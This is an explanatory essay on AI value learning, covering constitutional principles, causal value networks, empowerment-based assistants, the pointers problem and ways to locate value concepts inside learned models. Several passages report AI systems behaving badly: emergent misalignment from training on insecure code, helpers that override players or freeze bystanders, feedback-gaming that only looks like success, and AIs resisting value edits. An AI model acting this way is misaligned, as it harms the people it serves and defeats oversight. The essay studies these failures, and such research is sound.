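Training can also start from written principles. Anthropic's original constitutional AI method, from 2022, had a language model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of them. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude that mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, rather than listing standalone principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

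Anthropic expects reasons to generalise better than rules. One of its examples is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic. If training enforced this rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude might learn more broadly to protect itself rather than care for the people it talks to. A model that understood the rule's purpose could recognise the exceptions.

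Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained models using feedback based on a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became generally harmless and stopped expressing a desire for power, although nothing in the principle was about power. More specific principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. The experiment shows that models can generalise from a broad statement of values, but it didn't compare rules that came with reasons to the same rules without them.

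Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of a reason. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about AI's role in society. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the apparent reason for an action can greatly change what a model learns from it. But the reason here was part of the situation, not an explanation of anyone's values, so the experiment supports Anthropic's approach only indirectly.

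A reason also makes it possible to argue for an exception. If the assistant's reason for keeping the flat warm is that the cold is bad for Maria's father, it can sensibly open a window when there is smoke. But someone could also persuade it that a cold flat would toughen him up. Firm rules are less flexible, but it is harder to persuade the assistant to drop them, which is a good reason to keep some where a mistake would be very harmful.

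### From one value to another

People often value one thing because they value another, as when they value warmth for the sake of health. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such connections are essential because people care about far more than they can ever show through their actions. For example, most people have never had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. We can still be confident that a stranger doesn't want one, because we know people value their health and scorpions sting.

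Statistics about other people's choices can fill some of these gaps, as when a streaming service recommends a band that someone has never heard. De Font-Reaulx argues that this won't work for very personal situations or unprecedented events, which have few or no earlier cases to learn from. A more capable AI might bring about more of these situations and events.

He proposes calculating an outcome's value from what the person expects it to lead to:

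*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*).

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values the outcome *o* for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much *o* changes the expected value of another outcome, *x*, according to the person's beliefs. The sum should include only direct effects, since otherwise it could count the same benefit twice.

Suppose Maria's father gets a flu vaccination every autumn. Flu has a value of −100 to him, and he thinks the vaccine lowers his risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so its impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If he dislikes injections by 2, the vaccination is worth 4 to him in total. An assistant that has learned this formula can work out that an equally effective nasal spray is worth 6 to him, and that the injection is worth −2 if he is already immune. If it had learned only the number 4, it couldn't work out the value of the spray, and it would still book the injection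 if he were immune.

These calculations don't require sentences. De Font-Reaulx represents values and beliefs as a network of outcomes with causal links between them, and a program could use this network even if the outcomes were labeled only with numbers. The rats that start to want salty food when they lack salt seem to do something related. The inference requires a causal model in which a change to one value can affect others.

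Language is more useful for finding out what the network looks like. Maria's father may get vaccinated to avoid flu, to protect Maria or to chat with the nurse. To tell these reasons apart by observation, the assistant might have to wait for an autumn when he is already immune, or one when Maria is away. It could instead ask him why he goes. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises, then why he wants to be healthy, and so on until the man names something he wants for its own sake. Each answer reveals another link in the network. Asking could save the assistant years of observation, though it still has to judge whether Maria's father is being honest and knows his own reasons.

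The answers can also reveal mistaken beliefs. If he refuses the vaccine because he thinks it would raise his risk of flu to 15 per cent, the formula gives an impact of −5, which correctly predicts his refusal. With accurate beliefs he would value the vaccination at 4, after allowing for his dislike of injections. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on the value based on a person's actual beliefs or the value based on accurate ones, and gives the example of someone who smokes because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

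His argument against the view that human values are irreducibly complex is less convincing. The structure makes it easier to predict what people want as a means to something else, but a system still has to learn *r*(*o*) for everything they want for its own sake. Some people care about the survival of tigers or about Liverpool scoring, and a system couldn't predict either by reasoning from health and safety.

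The content of some outcomes in the network also depends on language. An assistant could store "Maria keeps her promise to her father" as a numbered outcome like any other, but to know which actions would keep the promise, it would have to represent what she told him.

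## Can a system help people without modelling their values?

A locked door separates Maria's father from half of the rooms in his building. The assistant can unlock it without knowing whether he wants to fetch a book or visit a neighbour, because he can do either once the door is open. Some researchers want to build assistants that always help like this, by giving people more control over their future and leaving them to decide what to do with it.

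### Four rooms and a locked door

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of this control, which they called empowerment. It treats a person's actions as a channel for sending information into the future and asks how much the channel can carry. For a person in situation *s*,

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*),

where *A* is what the person does and *S*′ is the situation some time later. The mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one tells us about the other:

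*I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

The first term is our uncertainty about where the person will end up, and the second is our remaining uncertainty once we know what they did. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. We take the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what someone could do rather than what they are likely to do.

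Suppose Maria's father can reach four rooms and always arrives in the one he chooses. His choice tells us which room he ends up in, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest if he picks each room a quarter of the time, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The locked door leads to four more rooms, so unlocking it raises his empowerment to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A helper that maximises his empowerment will therefore unlock the door.

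Outcomes don't add to a person's empowerment if he can't control them. A lift that took him to one of four floors at random, whatever button he pressed, would give him 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Outcomes that duplicate others don't add to it either. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors, one of them too small for the person and another leading to the same place as a third. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the two useful ones.

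### Why options might stand in for values

This approach could make concepts of value unnecessary because most goals are easier to achieve with more options. Maria can't know what her father will want in ten years, but she can be fairly sure he will be better able to get it if he is healthy and has some money. Alexander Turner and colleagues similarly found that, in reinforcement learning, the best policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open.

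In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of our values. The AI might need such a model to predict what people will do next, but he thinks the differences between people's values stop mattering when it plans far ahead. He also expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be most likely to change, so an AI that locked them in could do great harm. A selfish AI would already have to estimate its own empowerment, and an altruistic one could apply the same kind of estimate to someone else.

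Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved a formal link between empowerment and reward. They use a version called effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures how much people influence the future by acting as they actually do. For a long enough horizon,

√*E* ≤ (β/*e*) *J*,

where *J* is the average reward people receive, β is how reliably they choose the better action and *e* is about 2.72. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, so the decision model from inverse reinforcement learning returns here, although the helper doesn't use it. It also assumes that people can eventually reach every situation and that their rewards are spread evenly over all of them.

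The last assumption is strong. Suppose the helper can either unlock the door to the four extra rooms or repair a broken bathroom door. Unlocking the door gives Maria's father access to eight rooms, or 3 bits, while the repair gives him access to five, or about 2.3 bits. If he were equally likely to want any of the nine rooms, he could reach the one he wanted eight times in nine with the door unlocked, but only five times in nine with the bathroom door repaired. But anyone who knows why people need a bathroom would repair the bathroom door.

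Cannell treats empowerment as a good bound only on the long-term part of what people want, which is why his title includes "almost".

### Helpers that don't know the goal

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without telling the helpers what the leader wanted. The researchers estimated choice from the situations the leader could reach, which amounts to empowerment if actions have predictable results. In a small grid world, the helper learned to open a door for the leader. Cannell reports that in a game of tag, where helpers had to keep opponents from catching the leader, helpers that maximised the leader's choice did better than those trained with direct supervision. He suggests this was because maximising choice gave them feedback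 more often.

In the grid world, the helper's planning horizon also mattered. The leader's reward was at the end of a narrow tunnel, where the leader had few options. According to Cannell's account, a helper that planned far enough ahead got out of the way, but one with a shorter horizon blocked the tunnel to keep the leader from making what looked like a poor choice.

Du and colleagues compared helpers based on empowerment with helpers that infer the person's goal. In their simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and the helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials for each kind of helper.

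| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Considers two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Considers every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The helpers that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, so the helper got no new evidence and neither made progress. A helper that maximised empowerment would move the block because it was in the way. But it took nearly twice as many steps as a helper that chose between two goals, one of which was right, so knowing what someone wants is still valuable when the list of possible goals is short and includes the right one.

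Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. An artificial copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one also rewarded for empowerment. The copilot estimated empowerment by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. The added reward led the copilot to keep the lander slow and stable, which made the lander easier to steer.

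However, this experiment gave both copilots a goal by rewarding them for landing in the right place, and the empowerment bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When the researchers made the weight too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering lander can still reach more places than one that has landed.

Myers and colleagues wanted a method for more complicated settings. Their system learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The helper's reward is the logarithm of the probability the first prediction gives to what happens next, divided by the probability the second gives. If Maria's father visits four rooms equally often, the first prediction gives the right room a probability of 1 and the second gives it 1/4, so the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The system doesn't need to represent why he chose that room.

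They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table shows average scores with a simulated player trained on records of human play.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Infers rewards | Du and colleagues' method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

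The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but neither of the other two methods clearly beat a helper that acted at random. The new method scored 21 to 40 per cent higher than the random helper. Myers and colleagues haven't tested the new method with real people, and it needs to see what the person does, which may be difficult outside a game.

Effective empowerment can also fail to reward a helper for assisting someone with firm habits. If Maria's father always goes to the kitchen at eight, both predictions give the kitchen a probability of 1, so the helper's reward is log₂ 1 = 0. If the kitchen door is blocked and he always waits outside it, the reward is still zero, so the helper has no reason to clear his way to the kitchen.

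*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant completes whatever is predictable and leaves the rest to the programmer. It learns from the longest completions whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of about 0.85, but adding the fourth lowers this to 0.34, so the completion ends after three. The fourth word may involve a real decision, such as which of two databases to use.

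This is a sensible division of labour, and it doesn't require the assistant to guess what the program is for. But the language model learned what is predictable from what people usually write, so it may have learned a good deal about their goals. It could also finish an unusual programmer's work in the usual way, and so make a decision the programmer wanted to make differently.

### Helping one person at another's expense

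Maria and her father share a flat, and an assistant that gives her more options may leave him with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The assistant learned to help only the user, by moving boxes that blocked the way. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table gives the percentage of 100 layouts in which this happened.

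| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started behind a box in a corner and the assistant left the box there, because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

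Modelling the user's goal didn't prevent this harm, and with the most powerful assistant it made the harm much worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random. This assumption had nothing to do with concern for the bystander, so the protection it gives is fragile.

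One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 layouts where maximising the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and had no significant effect in the others, but the user collected significantly less reward. The researchers also chose to weight the two people equally. If Maria's father can reach only two rooms and she can reach sixteen, doubling either number adds one bit to the sum, so the sum gives no priority to her father, whom most people would help first.

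### Pain, children and expensive meals

Suppose Maria's father has a toothache that doesn't stop him from doing anything. Curing it would relieve him a great deal but add no bits to his empowerment, because he can reach the same rooms either way. Cannell concedes the general point, and thinks an AI that maximised someone's empowerment would probably make them wealthy and immortal and leave their happiness to them. It would try to remove suffering that limited their options, but would be very reluctant to let them die, even if they were still in pain.

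People also choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple whose holidays become much more limited once they have a child, and say an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. Similarly, Maria might ask her assistant to stop her from ordering cake because she knows she will want it at four o'clock, but by the simple measure the assistant should refuse.

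In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes turns this into a broader objection. People want power partly so that they can spend it on things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that aimed to give people as much future power as possible would never favour their spending it, because it would always value later power over present power. It would also prefer people who didn't want to spend it, and if it could alter human minds, it might remove their desire for anything except power.

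Cannell replied that the AI could aim to empower people by a particular date, such as 2048, regardless of what they did with that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that specific problem. Cannell also suggested adding a learned model of what people want in the short term, and a conservative model of humanity that would stop the AI from changing people too much. With the short-term model, an assistant could let someone spend $100 on a nice meal instead of saving it.

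These additions make the proposal much more plausible, but they bring back much of the value modelling that empowerment was supposed to replace. A model of short-term wants has to handle cases such as toothache, cake and mistaken beliefs about boilers. A conservative model of humanity has to treat losing the desire for friendship differently from losing a phobia, which requires some view of what matters to people.

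*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that most data on people's preferences capture their short-term wants, and that training on these data may fail to serve their long-term interests. Developers therefore already have models of short-term wants, and Cannell hopes that empowerment could help to serve the long-term interests. Byrnes suspects that if the other parts of the system were good enough, empowerment would be unnecessary or even harmful as a goal in itself. An AI that cared about human flourishing could still give people more options whenever this helped them flourish.

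There may also be a limit to how much control an agent can have while still learning from the world. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) describes Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity (roughly, how much its surroundings influence it). People often want some of that influence, as when they let a friend change their mind.

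### Who has options, and what counts as one

A helper can't maximise someone's empowerment until it has identified whose actions count. The formula for empowerment doesn't specify this, because it applies to anything with inputs and outputs. For example, a heater switch has one bit of empowerment if turning it on or off determines whether the room is warm. Byrnes similarly told Cannell that an AI would be doing the wrong thing if it tried to empower simple animatronic robots, which can give a strong impression of agency.

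Cannell thinks people care about animals and even imaginary creatures because the human mechanism for altruism is very general, perhaps too general. He also thinks agency comes in degrees and exists at different levels, so an organisation can be an agent made up of smaller ones. Even if he is right, an assistant would still need a way to decide whether to empower Maria, her household or the company she works for. Myers and colleagues avoid the question by specifying in advance which actions belong to the human.

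The helper also has to decide which futures count as different. One critic of Cannell's proposal imagined an AI that prepared 10,000 possible futures for the universe and chose among them by counting how often he blinked in the next hour. If he could blink the right number of times for any of them, he would have log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, of influence over the universe. Cannell answered that a proper calculation would also consider how many options the critic had within each future. This correction helps if most of the futures leave him powerless, but not if they differ only in ways he doesn't care about.

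Steiner's concern about levels of abstraction applies here too. A choice between eight toothpastes is worth 3 bits, while a choice between leaving a hospital and staying is worth only 1 bit if we count just those two outcomes. We think the second choice matters more because we divide up the future with human concepts, such as freedom and home. Looking further ahead would help, since leaving the hospital opens up many later choices and picking a toothpaste opens up hardly any. But Yang and colleagues looked only three steps ahead, and an exact calculation over years is not feasible. If Steiner is right that different minds would roughly agree on what it means to empower someone, the helper might learn suitable distinctions without having words for them, but it would still need those distinctions.

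Another difficulty is that people can use only the options they know about. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple calculation would count that money as ours already, although nobody could work out what to type, so he thinks the calculation should include only actions the person could realistically come up with. For the same reason, unlocking a door does little for Maria's father if he believes it is still locked.

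In the earlier notation, *a* = *f*(*w*, *b*, *s*), empowerment means a helper doesn't need *w*, what the person wants, for at least some long-term decisions. The helper still needs a concept of a person as someone who can act, who has beliefs about what is possible, and who remains the same person while their options grow. It doesn't need a word for any of this, but if it misjudged what counts as part of the person, it could give more options to Maria's phone rather than to Maria.

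## How could designers find the values inside a learned model?

Suppose Maria's assistant has learned to predict almost perfectly what her father will enjoy, regret or complain about. Information about his values must then be somewhere inside it, but the assistant could use that information just as well to sell him things he doesn't need. To make it help him, its designers have to find the part that represents what he values and connect it to the assistant's own goals.

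### A chill on the kidneys

AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the difficult part is working out what people's values refer to, not the values themselves. People care about the state of the world, not just their impressions of it. Maria's father wants her to get home safely, and a faked message from her wouldn't satisfy that wish. But he never observes her safety directly. "Maria" and "safe" are latent variables in his model of the world, which he infers from things like a voice on the phone. An AI meant to help him has to find what those variables correspond to in the world, or in its own model of it.

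People sometimes value things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help.

Suppose Maria's father avoids cold benches because he thinks they cause what his mother called a chill on the kidneys. The assistant's medical knowledge covers cold skin, back pain and urinary infections, but not chills on the kidneys. If the assistant matches the chill to cold skin, it will bring him a cushion. If it matches the chill to back pain, it will offer a painkiller, and if it matches the chill to an infection, it will suggest seeing a doctor. His own idea of a chill doesn't determine which match is right.

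Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI that tries to act on a person's values. If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it will make the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own, better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

To state the problem precisely, Wentworth treats a person as an agent who chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*],

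where *X* stands for the variables in the person's own model and the expectation uses the person's own beliefs. Behaviour depends only on this estimate, although the person cares about the true value of *u*(*X*). Even perfectly rational behaviour therefore leaves a lot out. Maria's father may sincerely care whether a stranger abroad is happy, but if nothing he does affects her, none of his choices will reveal it.

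An AI can also end up raising its estimate of how good the world is without improving the world. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, which they usually do only when the graves have been in the news. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they can't foresee all the effects, and some actions won't fit their model of the world at all, just as a medieval farmer couldn't have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

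A capable AI may well know what people mean, even when they talk about ghosts or chills, but Wentworth argues that this knowledge isn't enough. For example, an AI that has learned to get someone to press a button may understand exactly what that person means by a safe power generator and still supply a design whose dangers become apparent only after the button is pressed.

People often know what to do when one of their concepts turns out to refer to nothing. If the assistant explained that chills on the kidneys don't exist, Maria's father could say that he is really afraid of another infection like the one he had last winter. That would settle this case, but an AI whose model differed from ours in thousands of places would need a more general way to translate between its concepts and ours.

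### Would different learners form the same concepts?

Wentworth hopes that little translation will be necessary. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners will form the same concepts because the world itself makes some summaries of it more useful than others.

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) considers a simulation of every molecule in a human being. The simulation would predict everything the person did, so it would contain the person's values, but only in the sense that the body contains them, and nobody could point to where they were. Likewise, a molecular simulation of a forest has no single part that stands for a tree. Yet neural networks trained to predict images often have a neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees.

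Wentworth argues that most details of a tree make no predictable difference to anything far away. Random noise hides the effect of each molecule's position, but knowing that the tree is there still helps predict distant things. Similarly, which muscle Maria uses to turn her thermostat has no noticeable effect beyond her flat, but her wish to be warm also affects her gas bill, the jumpers she buys and where she goes on holiday. A system with limited memory will therefore predict better if it stores her wish rather than the muscle she used.

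In 2020 Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later said he endorsed a narrower claim, about the things people value rather than values themselves, and gave it a probability of at least 85 per cent. He was agnostic about whether "human values" is a natural abstraction. The difference matters for the assistant because it might share Maria's father's concepts of warmth, home and daughter but have no single concept for how he weighs them against one another.

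If a simple representation of values exists, ordinary training on human feedback might happen to connect it to the system's behaviour. Suppose Maria's father rates 100 evenings, and 90 of his ratings match how comfortable he was. If the ten errors are random, nothing predicts his ratings better than the concept of comfort the system already has, so training may well make the system pursue his comfort. But suppose all ten errors come from evenings when the assistant told him the flat was warm and he believed it. Then the rule "he approves when he thinks the flat is warm" predicts all 100 ratings, and training will favour that rule over the concept of comfort.

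The feedback must therefore be good enough to pick out his values but not detailed enough to reveal how his ratings come about. Wentworth accepts that such feedback may not exist, and expects the most likely failure to be a system that learns to look as if it is working. He gives this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success even if the representation exists. Multiplying by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent, close to his overall estimate of about 10.

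Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, expects an AI's concepts to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth works through the consequences in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). If a human concept took more space to express in the AI's terms than the AI had, designers couldn't make the AI pursue that concept or follow instructions that used it, and nobody could find the concept by looking inside the AI. An AI might want to keep humans around but mean something by "humans" that we wouldn't recognise. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at 10 to 20 per cent.

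Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find electrons among an AI's concepts, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects larger differences between human and AI concepts when the boundaries of a concept depend on the mind that uses it. "Easy to understand" is one example, since an AI that never makes an effort may have no use for a general notion of ease. Yudkowsky thinks values are heavily reflective in this sense. Wentworth agrees that many values are, because people care about feelings such as pain and delight and about controlling their own future.

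An AI can represent a feature of human minds without sharing it. As one commenter pointed out, anything that predicts human behaviour well has to model what goes on inside humans, so it will probably represent their values fairly explicitly. The commenter thought this would hold even for ideals that people fail to live up to, just as knowing the right answer helps someone predict which mistakes students will make in a maths test. This seems a good reply to the claim that human values will be missing from the AI's model, but as the commenter acknowledged, it doesn't show that the AI will care about them. Yudkowsky suspected that his main disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any intended goal.

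*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) raises another objection, suggesting that changing a system's sensors could prevent it from forming any given concept. For example, a system whose camera doesn't detect colour won't form the concept of blue. The hypothesis is therefore limited to learners that receive similar information. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing and video largely meets that condition, but one that observes Maria's father only through a thermometer does not.

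### Too many concepts that fit

Steiner raised almost the opposite worry, that there may be too many natural abstractions. People have several ways of talking about one another, and they use the word "values" for more than one of the concepts involved. Steiner argued that if any of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are.

The assistant might have separate concepts for what Maria's father chooses, what he enjoys and what keeps him healthy. These usually agree, so it is hard for designers to tell which one they have found. Suppose two of them agree on 95 per cent of ordinary evenings. If the designers check a candidate against 20 such evenings, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the two concepts agree on all of them. The designers would do better to look for unusual evenings on which the concepts conflict, but to do that they need to know what the alternative concepts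 are.

Some alternatives would never occur to designers. Charlie Steiner expects that an AI told to look for human values in whatever model predicts best would come up with things as strange as "Charlie wants to emit CO2". He emits carbon dioxide with every breath and would struggle hard against anyone who tried to stop him, so judged by persistence alone, this is among his strongest goals.

Part of the problem is that a goal depends on the concepts surrounding it. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner points out that an AI can't represent that he wants to go to the gym just by adding a variable for wanting to a model that describes the world as atoms. It also needs concepts of Steiner, of going somewhere and of a gym, all at a level of abstraction where wanting makes sense. He writes that "abstraction is contagious". He later favoured a separate model for people's values, in which human concepts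 are simple even though the predictions are worse overall.

He also doubts that designers could extract values as a separate object. A utility function covering every possible history of the world would be far too large to build, so an AI would have to keep consulting its abstract model of people while it planned. On this view, designers wouldn't find a compact module for Maria's father's values that they could remove and use elsewhere.

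A published reply to Steiner argues that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favour it more and can represent it more simply. An AI would tend to use the most natural of several similar concepts, so having many candidates needn't be a serious obstacle. But the reply also includes a guess that this concept would be something like a compressed summary of the values we would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue, rather than the values themselves. A commenter objected that this sounded like an obstacle after all. The objection seems right, because if the concept that is easiest to learn differs slightly from the one we want, different AIs will all tend to make the same mistake.

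### Finding "human flourishing" by its name

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes proposed using a phrase to locate the right concept. The plan is for a future AI that, like the brain in Byrnes's account, has a world model that produces thoughts and a value function that scores them.

He starts with a person. Suppose that someone you idolise tells you the moon is wonderful, and you are completely won over. You might start collecting moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose any villain who plans to blow the moon up. Nobody had to teach you these goals one by one, because the value you attach to the moon carries over to thoughts that include it. In a simple version, the score of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

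*V*(thought) = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*.

The designers would let the AI learn from text and video until it understood the phrase "human flourishing". They would then note which neurons became active when a character in a video said those words, check that the neurons represented the right concept, and edit the value function to give that concept a very high value and everything else zero. Suppose the value is 10. If "human flourishing" makes up 40 per cent of the thought of Maria's father having lunch with friends, that thought scores 4. The thought of him sitting alone in a warm room scores only 0.5 if the concept makes up 5 per cent of it, so the AI will prefer to arrange the lunch.

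Byrnes uses the phrase "human flourishing" to tell designers when to look for the AI's own concept, not as a definition. That concept, together with everything the AI has learned about people, supplies the meaning. He chose the phrase because people can recognise examples of human flourishing in ordinary life. He also considered "I am being helpful", but to find that concept, designers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour might look the same if it had other motives.

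The first danger is that the designers choose the wrong neurons, because several concepts could be active while a character says the words. They would have to find scenes that separate those concepts, as in this example.

| Scene | Human flourishing | Someone saying "human flourishing" | An inspiring speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mayor uses the phrase to praise a thriving town | Active | Active | Active |
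| The same town on an ordinary morning | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A fraudster uses the phrase to sell fake medicine | Inactive | Active | Active |

Byrnes agrees that designers would need this sort of check, and would want to study what the neurons connect to. The AI must also understand that videos aren't real, or it might be satisfied with films of happy people.

The edit causes other problems. An AI that gave everything else a value of zero might not recharge its batteries. Byrnes suggests letting its old values fade gradually while useful habits gain value from their connection with flourishing, although the AI might then pursue some of those habits for their own sake. The edit also has to happen after the AI understands the phrase but before it is able and willing to resist.

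Byrnes is less worried that the AI would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge the idea of doing so by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be brainwashed into thinking it was a paper circle on the ceiling. He has no solution for cases where the concept no longer clearly applies because the AI has learned more or the world has changed. For example, if people began to alter their bodies with technology, the AI might try to stop them because the result no longer resembled "human" flourishing. He calls his plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future, but it was the least bad one he knew of.

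### Finding a concept without a word

Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox* faces the same problem, as does Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis, but Cannell's solution doesn't use language. He thinks evolution had to connect innate drives to concepts that each brain learns for itself, in places that genes can't specify in advance. His name for the likely method is correlation-guided proxy matching. An artificial version would work like this:

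1. The designers build in a crude detector. Babies, according to Cannell, are born with one for faces that responds to little more than a smiley.
2. The rest of the network starts out almost random and learns to predict its surroundings. Over time it forms circuits for the things it encounters, including other people's emotions.
3. During a critical period, the system looks for the learned circuit whose activity best matches the detector's, and connects that circuit to its motives.
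4. The learned circuit goes on improving, so the system eventually responds to cases that the detector would miss.

The detector can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to match its target better than it matches anything else. Suppose an agent sees 100 scenes. Someone is distressed in ten, and cries in eight of those ten. A detector for crying faces is active in those eight scenes and in five others where something only looks like a crying face. A second version of the detector also responds to pained voices, so it picks up the two distressed people who don't cry. The table shows how many scenes each learned circuit shares with each detector, and the correlation between the two.

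| Learned circuit | Active scenes | Face detector | Face and voice detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is distressed | 10 | 8 shared, 0.66 | 10 shared, 0.79 |
| A face is crying | 8 | 8 shared, 0.76 | 8 shared, 0.70 |
| There is a loud noise | 25 | 6 shared, 0.19 | 7 shared, 0.21 |

Both detectors easily rule out loud noises. But the face detector matches the circuit for crying faces better than the circuit for distress, so an agent that relied on it would learn to care about tears. When voices are included, the distress circuit becomes the best match. This fits Cannell's account, in which empathy relies on several cues at once.

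Matching can also go wrong if the agent develops in unusual surroundings. Newly hatched geese follow the first large moving thing they see, which is normally their mother but can be a person. Cannell counts this imprinting as evidence for his theory, since a crude detector that binds to whatever is present during the critical period would be expected to make this mistake. He explains attraction to pictures of people and anger at inanimate objects in a similar way. An assistant that spent its critical period watching television might bind its concern to actors.

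These examples support the idea that brains use crude innate cues, but they don't show that brains then search for the best-correlated circuit. A simpler mechanism, in which the innate cue keeps producing the response by itself, would also make people angry at a jammed door.

Cannell suggests training some agents in a simulated world, using inspection tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' utility, and building a reduced version of those circuits into the next generation as the detector. He prefers this to copying all of the brain's cues. It could give a far better match than a smiley, but to recognise the right circuits in the first generation, the designers would need to know what to look for and how to test for it, which is where Byrnes's plan begins. Timing is also a problem, because an agent that becomes altruistic too early may not yet understand others well enough,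 and one that becomes altruistic too late may already be powerful and selfish.

Both methods look for the right concept using an easily obtained signal that tends to occur with it, and both can instead find a concept that fits the signal better, such as crying faces or inspiring speeches. A phrase has the advantage that people can apply it to new scenes to check the result. Cannell's method could work in a system without language, as long as its designers choose several cues that fail in different ways.

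### How readable are individual neurons?

Both plans are easier if people can tell what the parts of a network represent. Until recently, most researchers thought that individual neurons were too hard to interpret to be much help. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

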